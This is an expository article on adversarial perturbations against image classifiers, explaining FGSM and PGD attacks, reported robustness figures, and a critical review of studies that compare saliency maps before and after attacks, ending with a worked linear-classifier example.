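# Do imperceptible adversarial perturbations reveal distorted reasoning in image classifiers?

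## Adversarial perturbations, saliency maps and what distorted reasoning could mean

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label, such as "panda". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through many steps of simple arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights, come from training on labelled photographs. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to change the model's prediction while a person would still give the original label. The altered input is called an adversarial example, a term that goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered photographs so slightly that the copies are hard to tell from the originals, but AlexNet, a well-known network of the time, labelled the copies "ostrich".

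In the most familiar example, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, which changed GoogLeNet's label from "panda" to "gibbon". GoogLeNet is a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The pattern changed each pixel value by at most .007, which on GoogLeNet's scale is about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The experiment appears in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the image with both labels.

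The classifier gives the original and perturbed images different labels, so its computation must differ between them. Whether that difference counts as distorted reasoning depends on the definition of "distorted reasoning". Here, "reasoning" means the computation that leads from pixels to label and doesn't imply deliberation. Many researchers try to answer the question with saliency maps, which score how much each part of an image matters to a class, but they disagree on whether an attack changes those maps.

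### The formal definition

Treat an image $x$ as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. Let $f(x)$ be the label that the classifier returns. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the definition in its usual form. An altered image $x' = x + \delta$ is an adversarial example if

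$$\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') \ne f(x).$$

That is the untargeted case, in which any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label $t$ and needs $f(x') = t$. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed, as measured by the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$. The maximum norm ($p = \infty$) is the largest change to any single number, so an attack may alter every pixel as long as it alters each one only a little. The Euclidean norm ($p = 2$) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over many.

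Szegedy and colleagues had instead fixed the target label and searched for the smallest $\|\delta\|_2$ that produced it, while keeping every pixel in its valid range. This measures the distance to the nearest image with the wrong label, whereas the budget version tests only whether there is one within a chosen distance.

The effect of a perturbation depends on its direction as well as its size, and an attack is a method for finding a direction that causes errors. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial examples with digits under random noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Perturbations about a sixteenth of that size, made for that network, reduced its accuracy to zero.

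### How an attack finds the perturbation

Training uses a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is large when a model with weights $\theta$ gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attack holds the weights still and adjusts the pixels to raise it. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ lists, for every pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value grew. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), keeps only the sign of each entry:

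$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Every pixel value with a non-zero gradient changes by exactly $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with the target $t$ and subtracts the step to lower the loss for the target. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no perturbation within the same maximum-norm limit could change it more.

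Over a whole step the loss of a deep network usually bends, so a stronger attack takes several short steps and recomputes the gradient after each. This is projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $t$ counts the steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ brings any pixel value that is more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back within that limit. Stevinson and colleagues, for instance, take 50 steps, each a quarter of the budget, and restart the attack five times.

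PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks were unlikely to do much better, though isolated worse perturbations might exist.

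### What "imperceptible" means in practice

The inequality in the definition does not measure what a human viewer can see. Because a computer can check it instantly, it has become the working test for "imperceptible". A perturbation passes if it stays within a budget that looks harmless in sample images. Researchers rarely test this on people. Mądry and colleagues wanted their set of allowed changes to capture perceptual similarity, but they used the maximum norm from earlier work and left fuller notions of similarity to future research. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that a classifier has no good reason to respond to changes finer than the camera or file format can record.

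The budget also depends on the data, and some budgets allow plainly visible changes. On MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, Goodfellow and colleagues used an $\varepsilon$ of .25, on the grounds that people can still read the digits easily. The attack raised the error rate of a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, from 1.6% to 99% on separating 3s from 7s. Those digits count as adversarial examples because a reader would keep the original label, even though the changes are easy to see. For photographs, the usual budgets are a few steps on the 255-step brightness scale, written 2/255 or 4/255, and changes that small are more plausibly invisible.

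### How vulnerable current classifiers are

Years of work on defences have not removed the problem. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) tested 326 publicly available ImageNet models, and nearly every model without special protection fell below 10% accuracy under AutoAttack. This standard set of attacks combines three that have full access to the model with one that uses only its outputs, and keeps the worst result (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *EasyRobust*).

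That left too little spread to rank models. Hesse and colleagues also cite criticism that AutoAttack alters images enough to make the changes easy to detect. Their main comparison therefore uses FGSM and PGD and reports each model's accuracy under attack as a share of its accuracy on clean images. Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture, kept 11% on average. Vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and let every patch exchange information with the others, kept 20%, so both groups lost most of their correct answers. Hesse and colleagues advise caution in comparing the groups because they differ in more than architecture.

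The main protection is adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples so that it resists them. The table compares standard models with protected ones. The figures for standard models come from *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (Evans, Jandu and colleagues, 2026). Those for protected models come from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) and are based on a random sample of 1,000 ImageNet images.

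| Model | Type | Training | Attack, stated budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | standard | PGD, 2/255 | 80.0% | 5.1% |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | standard | PGD, 2/255 | 80.1% | 9.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | adversarial | AutoAttack, 4/255 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| Swin-L | transformer | adversarial | AutoAttack, 4/255 | 79.7% | 62.3% |
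| ConvNeXt-L | convolutional | adversarial | AutoAttack, 4/255 | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| ResNet-101 | convolutional | adversarial | AutoAttack, 4/255 | 71.0% | 42.2% |

The perturbations used on the standard models were probably larger than the stated limit of 2/255 per pixel value, a little over 3/255 on average. Evans and colleagues report image quality after each attack as a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 38 decibels, whereas changes within that limit would leave at least 42. Even the best protected model in the table loses 17 percentage points.

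### Saliency maps

Before a classifier $f$ outputs probabilities for an image $x$, it computes a score, called a logit, for every class. The logit of class $c$ is $z_c(x)$. A saliency map $S(x, f, c)$ is an image-shaped array that scores how much each pixel or region of $x$ matters to $z_c(x)$. Changing the image, the classifier or the class can change the map.

The plain gradient is the simplest method:

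$$S_i = \left|\frac{\partial z_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

A pixel scores high if a slight change to it would move the logit a great deal. For colour images one commonly keeps the largest of the three colour values at each pixel. The attacks above draw on the same quantities. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient that FGSM and PGD follow is a weighted sum of the logit gradients,

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_k \big(p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y]\big)\,\nabla_x z_k,$$

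where $p_k$ is the probability the model gives to class $k$ and the bracket equals 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. The attack pushes the correct logit down and the others up, in proportion to their probabilities.

Guided backpropagation is a variant that produces cleaner-looking pictures. Many networks pass their signals through rectifiers, units that let positive values through and set negative ones to zero. On the way back from the logit to the pixels, an ordinary gradient stops at any rectifier whose input was negative. Guided backpropagation also discards negative signals travelling backwards. If $a_i^{l}$ is the input to rectifier $i$ in layer $l$ and $R_i^{l+1}$ the signal arriving from above, the signal passed down is

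$$R_i^{l} = \mathbf{1}[a_i^{l} > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R_i^{l+1} > 0]\;R_i^{l+1}.$$

The map is what reaches the pixels.

Grad-CAM works at a coarser scale. A convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps $A^1, A^2, \dots$, small grids that record where in the picture a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the chosen logit over each grid, uses the average as that grid's weight, and adds the weighted grids together:

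$$w_k^c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad S^c = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k^c A^k\Big),$$

with $N$ the number of cells in a grid. The result is then enlarged to the size of the image. In a ResNet-50 the last such grid has 7 by 7 cells, so one cell stands for a block of 32 by 32 pixels. Transformers do not all have feature maps of this kind, and for them Mao and colleagues supply attention rollout, which tracks how the patches exchange information from layer to layer.

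Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a blank reference image to the real image, then multiplies each pixel's average by that pixel's change in value between the two images. LIME hides random combinations of image regions, records the class probability each time, and fits a linear model whose coefficients serve as the importance of the regions.

### Which class the map explains

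Comparing saliency maps before and after a perturbation requires a rule for choosing the class $c$. A predicted-class map uses whichever class the model predicts for that image, so in the panda example the original gets a panda map and the adversarial example gets a gibbon map. Both the image and the class have changed, so these maps might differ even if the perturbation had no effect on the map for either class. A fixed-class map uses the same class, panda or gibbon, for both images. Drawing the gibbon map for the original photograph is therefore an easy control. If it already resembles the gibbon map of the adversarial example, the difference between the predicted-class maps comes mostly from the switch of class.

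The label depends on which logit is largest, so a saliency map of one logit omits how the pixels affect the competing class. A contrastive map uses the difference $z_{\text{gibbon}} - z_{\text{panda}}$, for example by taking its gradient, to mark the pixels that favour one class over the other.

### Three readings of "distorted reasoning"

Saliency maps most directly address the relocated-evidence reading, in which the decision depended on one part of the picture before the attack, such as the panda's face, and depends on another afterward, such as the leaves behind it. A fixed-class or contrastive map that shifts from the face to the leaves would support this reading. It would be stronger evidence if covering the leaves in the adversarial example made "gibbon" lose its lead and covering the face did not. If the face still matters as much as it did before the attack and the leaves still matter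 as little, the evidence has not moved, even though the label has changed.

Distorted reasoning could also mean abnormal activity, in which the hidden layers respond to an adversarial example in a way that natural images do not produce. *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives an example of evidence for this, using an altered panda image that the network classified as a monkey. An expert traced the neurons that mattered to that classification. Their path diverged from the normal panda image's at a particular layer, and the activity lacked a feature characteristic of pandas that was present for the normal image.

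Such a departure is not necessarily abnormal, because any picture that the network labels "monkey" must diverge from a panda's path somewhere. Testing for distorted reasoning therefore also requires a comparison with the pictures of real guenon monkeys that the expert brought in. Activity outside the range of both natural pandas and natural monkeys would be evidence of distortion, especially if random noise of the same size did not have the same effect. Activity that an ordinary monkey picture, or an ordinary ambiguous one, could have produced would be evidence against it.

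The rival interpretation is ordinary processing, in which the network applies its usual computation to a changed input. This is trivially true of every attack, because the weights do not change. The testable version is that the responses the network learned for natural images also explain its response to the altered one. If so, a description of the network fitted only to natural images should predict which perturbations succeed and how far they move the logits. If that description works on natural images but fails on adversarial examples, the failure is evidence against this interpretation.

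In Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, a model sums weighted pixels, so many tiny, well-chosen changes add up to a large one even though every step of the sum is ordinary. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proposes another explanation, that the perturbation contains features of another class that people can recognise. Averaging the perturbations from several networks revealed frog-like shapes. If a perturbation adds frog-like features to the picture, a network that moves towards "frog" is working normally. The paper acknowledges that other factors may also contribute.

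These readings can overlap. The network may draw its evidence from a new part of the image but process it in the usual way. Abnormal activity and ordinary processing conflict more directly, but both can describe the same attack at different levels. Stevinson and colleagues argue that an attacker can activate a network's internal features "in combinations natural data never produces", which fits abnormal activity. In their account, though, each class score still comes from the same weighted sum used for natural images, which fits ordinary processing. A measurement can therefore distinguish the two only if researchers specify which layer they are measuring and which natural images they are using for comparison.

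## Saliency maps compared before and after an attack

To test whether an attack moves the evidence a network uses, several teams have compared saliency maps of a photograph drawn before and after the attack. Some report that the bright parts of the map move or scatter, and others that the two maps look alike. Many of their papers call the bright parts the network's "attention", which here means the pixels or regions with high scores.

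### Attacks that appear to move the map

Vargas and Su proposed in 2020 that adversarial examples exist because of "conflicting saliency". In their account, altering a pixel strengthens or weakens the influence of the small patch around it. The effect spreads from layer to layer and either dies out or grows until it changes the label. They visualised this spread with propagation maps. On this hypothesis, an attack works by diverting the network to another part of the image, which is the relocated-evidence reading.

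*Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* (Kotyan and Vargas, 2021) tested the hypothesis on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes. It compared PGD with Pixel Attack, which changes a few pixels by a large amount and needs only the network's outputs. A few strongly altered pixels can be easy to see in images this small, so PGD is the better test of imperceptible perturbations.

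For each original and each attacked image, they drew one map for the true class and one for the wrong class that the attack produced, so their results include both fixed-class and predicted-class maps. They used both Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer and pixel gradients computed with guided backpropagation.

| Attack | Method | Predicted-class map | True-class map | Wrong-class map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
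| Pixel Attack | guided gradient | moves to the altered pixels | barely changes | changes |
| Pixel Attack | Grad-CAM | moves towards the altered pixels or away from them | barely changes | changes |
| PGD | guided gradient | spreads out around the object | spreads out | spreads out |
| PGD | Grad-CAM | stays in the same region | changes strongly | comes to resemble the original true-class map |

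The Grad-CAM results for PGD are evidence against the view that the attack makes the network rely on a different part of the image. The region that supported the true class before the attack supports the wrong class afterwards. Kotyan and Vargas conclude that PGD leaves the region of interest intact and manipulates the activity inside the network. They still count both attacks as support for conflicting saliency, because both distort the maps in some way. But a gradient map can become more diffuse even if the network still relies on the same region.

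Their evidence is a set of example images overlaid with the maps. They report neither the distance between maps nor how often each pattern occurred. They also did not alter random pixels for comparison, although the map might highlight a single pixel of an extreme colour whether or not that pixel changes the label. Their gradient maps have a further weakness, because earlier researchers had found that guided backpropagation depends little on the class or even on the network's weights. They write that intermediate layers lose attention for the correct class, but their Grad-CAM maps cover only the last convolutional layer.

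*Now You See It, Now You Don't* (Foote, Asif and colleagues, 2021) found a clearer shift in a ResNet-18 trained to detect tumour cells in patches of breast tissue. Positive patches contained at least five tumour cells, and negative patches contained none. The network reached 89% accuracy. PGD flipped every label it was tried on, even when no pixel value could change by more than 0.5, which the paper gives as the smallest change that alters a stored pixel. The researchers also computed one universal perturbation from the training images. When they added it to 376 tumour patches that the network had classified correctly, the network missed 319 of them (84.8%).

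In the example maps, the bright areas sit on tumour cells before the attack. They move away from those cells when the attack turns a positive patch into a negative one. When it turns a negative patch into a positive one, they move towards healthy cells, which Foote and colleagues suggest the network now treats as tumour cells. The paper does not state which class score the maps explain. This may not matter for a network with two classes, because the gradients of the two probabilities differ only in sign and a map of absolute values is the same for both, but maps of the two logits can still differ.

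The study also tested the perturbations on a person, which few map comparisons do. A pathologist labelled 20 tumour patches and their attacked versions, in two sets. The pathologist found tumour in 17 of the originals in one set and 18 in the other, and in 18 of the attacked patches in both sets. The network had missed tumour in all 20 attacked patches. The perturbations therefore hardly affected the pathologist's labels.

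Foote and colleagues argue that the network relies partly on non-robust features, patterns that predict the label on natural images but that a small perturbation can reverse. In a two-dimensional plot of activity in the second-to-last layer, patches that the attack switched to "negative" lay closer to real negatives than to real positives. They take this as a sign that the attack does more than disrupt the network with noise. However, the network computes the final label directly from that layer, so any patch with a new label must have moved some way towards the other class. They drew no saliency maps for random noise of the same size, so it is unclear how far such noise alone would have moved the bright areas.

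### Attacks that appear to leave it in place

In *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, Gu and Tresp (2019) found almost the opposite on larger photographs. They attacked ImageNet photographs on VGG16, an older convolutional network, using three methods: FGSM; the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps; and the Carlini and Wagner attack, in a version that keeps the Euclidean size of the perturbation small. They then drew maps for the class the network predicted for each image. With every existing saliency method they tried, the maps of the clean and attacked images were "visually the same".

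This could be evidence that the network still uses the same object to reach the wrong label. Gu and Tresp reject a related argument, that still finding the object under attack is a merit of the saliency methods. They think a map that stays the same when the decision changes cannot explain the decision.

That comparison was also visual, but Nur and Sadat (2024) measured the maps numerically in *Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Model Explainability*. They took 189 ImageNet photographs and outlined the main object in each with the Segment Anything Model, a network that separates objects from their surroundings. They selected the images by hand, keeping those with a single object and a clean outline, and skipped classes 41 to 79 because they found the snakes and lizards in them upsetting.

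The classifier was EfficientNetV2B0, a compact convolutional network. They attacked it with FGSM and with ten steps of BIM, both at a budget of 2.5%, which is about 6/255 if the percentage refers to the full brightness range. They made saliency maps for the network's predictions with Grad-CAM, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image. They kept the top 15% of pixels from each map and compared them with the object's outline. Their main score was intersection over union, the area shared by those pixels and the outlined region divided by the total area the two cover.

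| Condition | Accuracy | Grad-CAM overlap | SmoothGrad overlap | LIME overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.94% | 34.66% | 19.83% | 24.78% |
| FGSM | 58.73% | 33.67% | 19.63% | 24.57% |
| BIM | 45.50% | 32.75% | 19.46% | 24.63% |

Accuracy fell by almost half under BIM, but the overlap scores barely changed. A second score, the root mean square error between map and outline, rose by at most about one percentage point. Nur and Sadat suggest that their two measures may not be sensitive enough to detect the attacks.

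That explanation is plausible, because the scores don't measure how an image's map differs before and after the attack. Suppose a bird fills 45% of a photograph. A map whose top 15% lies wholly on the bird scores 15/45, or 33%, so an attack that moved the map from the head to a wing would not change the score. The results do suggest that the maps did not shift from the object to the background on a large scale.

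The averages also include attacks that failed. BIM reduced the number of correct labels from about 170 to 86, so more than half of the images did not go from a correct label to a wrong one. If the whole fall in Grad-CAM overlap came from the roughly 84 images that did change in this way, their overlap would have dropped by about 4.3 points on average, compared with 1.9 across all images. Even that drop would be modest against a starting value of 34.66%.

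### Subtracting one class's map from another's

Gu and Tresp attributed the similarity of their maps to guided backpropagation, which they found highlights nearly the same pixels for different classes. They fine-tuned VGG16 on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs that often contain several kinds of object, and drew a map for each class present in a picture. For any two classes in the same picture, almost all pixels were either zero in both maps or nonzero in both.

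The scores did differ in size, with the gap between two maps' average scores ranging from 0 to 80% of the larger average. Published maps don't show this gap because researchers rescale each map before displaying it.

Their remedy is a contrastive map, which they call enhanced guided backpropagation. To find the pixels that favour class $k$ over class $m$, it takes these steps:

1. Draw the guided backpropagation map for each class, $s^k$ and $s^m$.
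2. In each colour channel, divide every score by the sum of the scores in that channel, written $|s^k|$ or $|s^m|$.
3. Subtract the map for $m$ from the map for $k$.
4. Set negative results to zero.

For each channel, this gives

$$D^k = \max\left(0,\ \frac{s^k}{|s^k|} - \frac{s^m}{|s^m|}\right).$$

A four-pixel picture might have the scores (0, 2, 4, 2) for "kite" and (0, 6, 3, 3) for "vulture". The same three pixels have nonzero scores in both maps. Dividing each map by its sum, 8 or 12, gives (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25) and (0, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25). After subtraction, only the third pixel favours "kite", although its raw scores were close, at 4 and 3. Gu and Tresp divide by the sum instead of the maximum because the largest score is often a noisy outlier. They treat the colours separately because a class with little of its total score in red would otherwise lose its whole red channel in the subtraction.

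The calculation leaves a gap in their argument. Dividing by the sum gives both maps the same average, which removes the difference in averages they had measured. Only a difference in pattern remains, and they needed separate evidence for that. The result is also not exactly the gradient of the difference between two logits. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals as it moves back through the network, so subtracting the two logits' maps doesn't give the map of their difference. The rescaling also removes information about how strongly each logit responds overall.

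Gu and Tresp did see a change in the contrastive maps. In a photograph of a vulture, the map marked the head both before any attack and after an attack that failed to change the label. When an attack changed the label to "kite", another bird of prey, the map for "kite" marked the vulture's wings. Ordinary guided backpropagation showed the same prominent outlines each time. In other examples, the contrastive maps moved from an animal's head to its body or to the background. Gu and Tresp conclude that the network was focused on the wrong parts of the image.

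The failed attacks are a partial control because they perturbed the image but the map stayed on the head. The map moved only when the label changed. This is consistent with the attack changing where the classifier finds its evidence, but also with a simpler explanation, that the vulture's wings always looked more like a kite's than its head did. A saliency map for "kite" on the original photograph would distinguish between these explanations.

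To test the maps, Gu and Tresp took images altered by the Carlini and Wagner attack, ranked the pixels by their scores in a map, and disturbed a growing share of them, starting with the highest-scoring. If a map marks the pixels that caused the wrong label, disturbing them should restore the right one. Disturbing pixels in the order given by the contrastive maps restored more accuracy than using the other methods' maps. Disturbing too many pixels lowered accuracy again, because it also destroyed the real object in the image.

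This result shows that the contrastive maps locate pixels that matter to the misclassification, which comparing maps side by side cannot show. It does not establish whether the network drew its evidence from different parts of the image after the attack. The attack follows gradients, so it probably makes effective changes at sensitive pixels. Disturbing those pixels may cancel the perturbation, regardless of where the network was drawing its evidence.

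### Random noise as a control

Any change to an image can slightly alter its saliency map. To attribute an alteration to an attack, researchers need to know how much a harmless change of similar size would alter the map. In *NoiseCAM*, Tan, Renkhoff and colleagues (2023) made this comparison on VGG-16 with 5,000 ImageNet photographs. For each adversarial perturbation, they generated Gaussian noise (random values drawn from a bell curve) with the same mean and standard deviation.

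They scaled both kinds of change to five strengths, from 25% to 400% of the original perturbation. At every convolutional layer, they compared the maps for the clean and altered images by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps have the same pattern, regardless of overall brightness. They call these maps Grad-CAM, but their formula reshapes the signs of a layer's gradients and contains no weighted feature maps.

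Gaussian noise also shifted the maps, though generally less than adversarial perturbations did, and it rarely changed the label. A shifted map is therefore weak evidence of an attack by itself, since the network can tolerate some shift and still classify the image correctly. Both noise and adversarial perturbations had larger effects in deeper layers, with some fluctuation, and the first convolutional layer of the fifth and last block was especially sensitive to both.

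To compare layers, Tan and colleagues called a layer "compromised" if its map deviated more than the median deviation under matching noise. They report that the probability of a layer being compromised was about 40% for the weakest attacks and rose to about 80% when the strength was "greater than 2 or less than 0.25". These figures are hard to interpret because no attack was weaker than 0.25, and the paper elsewhere reports more deviation at 0.25 than at 2 or 4.

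Because the threshold is the median deviation among noisy images, noise alone would "compromise" a given layer about 50% of the time. A rate of 40% is therefore no evidence of an effect, whereas 80% is well above chance. If the percentages instead refer to the chance of compromising at least one layer, the baseline for noise would be higher than 50%, and even 80% might not be clearly above it.

The choice of attack further limits the comparison. Tan and colleagues used DLFuzz, a tool for testing software that contains neural networks. Within a limit on the size of the perturbation, it maximises

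$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i - c + \lambda \sum_{i} n_i,$$

where $c$ is the score of the original prediction, the $c_i$ are the scores of $K$ rival classes, and the $n_i$ are the activations of selected neurons. The last term rewards the attack for exciting extra neurons whether or not they help to change the label, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the reward. Some of the additional deviation could come from this term. PGD has no such term, so the result may not carry over to it. Even with this attack, the researchers found an adversarial example for only 48% of the photographs.

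The noise was also an imperfect match for the perturbations. It had the same mean and spread but was even across the image, whereas the perturbations formed clusters and patterns. Applying each perturbation to a different photograph would have kept its pattern while removing most of its fit to the original image.

Tan and colleagues found map deviation unreliable for detecting attacks and built a detector, NoiseCAM, to replace it. At an early layer, NoiseCAM computes two weights for each feature map, one shared by all positions and one specific to each position. It subtracts the specific weight from the shared one and weights the feature map by the result, which is meant to leave only the activity caused by the perturbation. NoiseCAM flags an attack if the final map has more than three clusters. In their example, an attacked image of a space shuttle that the network labelled "lampshade" produced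 a patterned map, while the original image and a version with matched noise produced blank ones. This shows that the perturbation leaves traces in early layers that matched noise does not, but not that the network based the label "lampshade" on those places. An attack designed to excite neurons is also particularly likely to leave such traces.

### Grad-CAM figures in recent attack papers

Papers that introduce a new attack often include Grad-CAM maps from before and after the attack. Three such papers from 2026 make claims about where the evidence lies in the image, and two of them use visible attacks.

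In *STROKE*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) cover parts of an image with small coloured rectangles that look like scratches. With a nominal 2% of the pixels covered, they changed a ResNet-50's predicted label for 98.4% of images. They show a few examples in which the saliency map for the predicted class moves away from the object, and write that the maps "often shift". They present these examples as a qualitative illustration and suggest only that the strokes can influence the network's attention.

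In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) use an image generator to place a second object behind the main one. To make a ResNet-50 label a teapot "castle", for instance, they add a castle to the background and then adjust the whole image to favour that label. Human judges still named the original subject as the main content in 5,398 of 5,400 images. The Grad-CAM map for "castle" was brightest on the added castle in one version of the attack and more spread out over the background in another.

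Jiang and colleagues state that such maps do not establish that the added object helped cause the classification, and they tested this separately. They painted the visible part of the object white in 1,130 images that the network had assigned to the target class. In 597 of them (52.8%), the network no longer ranked the target class first. In the other 47.2%, it still gave the wrong label, even though the object meant to cause the error was covered. Many of these classifications therefore probably depended on the added object, but the whitening itself may account for some of the changes, because there was no comparison with a white patch of equal size elsewhere in the image.

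In another example, they added a minivan to an image of a cat to try to change its label to "ambulance". In one version, "ambulance" ranked only third, yet its Grad-CAM map still highlighted the minivan. The map correctly located the support for that class, but it could mislead a reader because that support did not decide the label.

The remaining paper, *XSPA* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2026), presents its attack as imperceptible. The attack alters about 1% of the pixels, all on two thin diagonal lines that form an X. It targets CLIP-style encoders, which classify a picture by matching it to short texts, and reduces the accuracy of one from 97% to 30%. The paper's Grad-CAM figure shows compact bright areas on elephants, stop signs and boats before the attack, and weaker, scattered areas after it. The paper concludes that the X redirects attention to the background.

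It is doubtful that these perturbations are imperceptible. In the paper's tests of the attack's settings, a pixel value could change by up to 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale, about sixteen times the common limit of 4/255. A language model rated the images for naturalness on a four-point scale, giving the originals 3.65 and the attacked versions between 2.71 and 2.89. Hu and colleagues do not measure how much the saliency maps changed, or show maps for a random perturbation of the same strength.

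### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the kind of map. Kotyan and Vargas saw the gradient maps spread out under PGD while the predicted-class Grad-CAM map stayed in place, so two teams using different maps could report opposite results for the same attacked image. Grad-CAM can also miss a change within one of its large cells. But the kind of map does not explain everything, because Kotyan and Vargas saw a change with guided backpropagation and Gu and Tresp did not. The two studies used different networks and image sizes, and rescaling may have played a part. If the brightest pixel in a map loses half its score and the rest stay the same, rescaling makes the others look twice as bright, and the map appears more diffuse.

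A saliency map can appear stable or changed after an attack depending on which class it explains. In Kotyan and Vargas's PGD experiment, the Grad-CAM map for the predicted class suggested stability, whereas the map for the true class changed strongly. The true-class map shows where the correct label lost support, but the claim that an attack relocated evidence concerns where the evidence for the predicted label lies. Gu and Tresp's contrastive maps come closer to addressing that claim because they compare two classes directly, but they also switch class when the label changes.

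Shifts in a saliency map are easy to produce and explain when the attack is visible. A stroke can cover the part of the object that the network relies on, and an added castle contains real castle features that the network can detect. A shift in the map then reflects something that is in the picture. We can infer little from this about PGD, which spreads small changes over the whole image and adds no new object for the map to highlight.

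Each study also lacked at least one control that another had. Tan and colleagues used random noise, Gu and Tresp looked at failed attacks, and Kotyan and Vargas drew maps of both classes for the clean image. No study combined these controls on the same images with a direct measure of the distance between maps. So a map could shift under an imperceptible attack because the classifier relies on a different part of the image, because the predicted class changed, or because the map is so sensitive that random noise would shift it too.

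## What a saliency map can and cannot register, in theory

Comparing saliency maps before and after an attack gives results that fit several explanations. A linear classifier shows why, because it computes only one weighted sum of pixel values per class, so it is easy to check what an attack changes and what stays the same.

### A linear classifier worked through

Suppose a classifier has two classes and takes the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, each between 0 and 1. Its logits are

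$$z_1(x) = w_1\cdot x + b_1, \qquad z_2(x) = w_2\cdot x + b_2.$$

Every weight in $w_1$ is 0.001 or −0.001 on the left half of the image and zero on the right half. Every weight in $w_2$ is zero on the left half and 0.001 or −0.001 on the right half. For some photograph, the margin $m = z_1 - z_2$ is 1, so the classifier labels it class 1.

An attacker who can change each value by at most 2/255 moves every value in the left half by that amount against the sign of its weight in $w_1$, and every value in the right half by the same amount along the sign of its weight in $w_2$. Each half holds 75,264 values, so $z_1$ falls by 75,264 × 0.001 × 2/255, or about 0.59, and $z_2$ rises by the same amount. The margin drops by about 1.18, to −0.18, and the label changes to class 2.

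The gradient of a weighted sum is its list of weights, whatever the image. The gradient maps are therefore:

| Map | Clean image | Altered image |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | 0.001 on the left, 0 on the right | 0 on the left, 0.001 on the right |
| Class 1 | 0.001 on the left, 0 on the right | the same |
| Class 2 | 0 on the left, 0.001 on the right | the same |
| Contrastive, $z_1 - z_2$ | 0.001 everywhere | the same |

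The predicted-class map moves from one half of the picture to the other, the largest shift a map can show, only because the attack changes which class the map explains. The classifier computes the same two sums with the same weights before and after the attack, and the right half already counted towards class 2 in the clean photograph.

The evidence has not shifted from one half to the other when measured by contribution to the margin, either. If each half contributed 0.5 to the clean margin, each contributes about −0.09 to the altered one, so both contributions changed sign and remained equal.

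The unchanged maps are just as easy to misread. They are identical to the last digit, even though each logit moved by 0.59 and the label changed. A gradient measures how sensitive a score is to the pixels, and that sensitivity can stay constant while the score changes.

Integrated gradients multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, so it does register the attack here, but too faintly to see. With a black reference image, a pixel value of 0.5 in the left half gets a score of 0.0005 or −0.0005 for class 1. The attack changes that score by 0.0000078, or 1.6%. There are 75,264 such changes, all in the same direction, and together they account for the whole fall in $z_1$.

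### Attributing the change of label

Researchers can also ask which pixel changes account for the change in the margin. Integrated gradients can answer this if its path starts at the clean image $x$ instead of a blank one and ends at the altered image $x'$. The share of pixel value $i$ is

$$a_i = (x'_i - x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}\big(x + \alpha(x' - x)\big)\,d\alpha,$$

and the shares add up to $m(x') - m(x)$, a property called completeness. In the linear example the gradient is constant along the path, so every one of the 150,528 values receives the same share, about −0.0000078, and together they make up the −1.18. The resulting map is uniformly grey. No half of the picture, and no object in it, is more responsible for the new label than any other.

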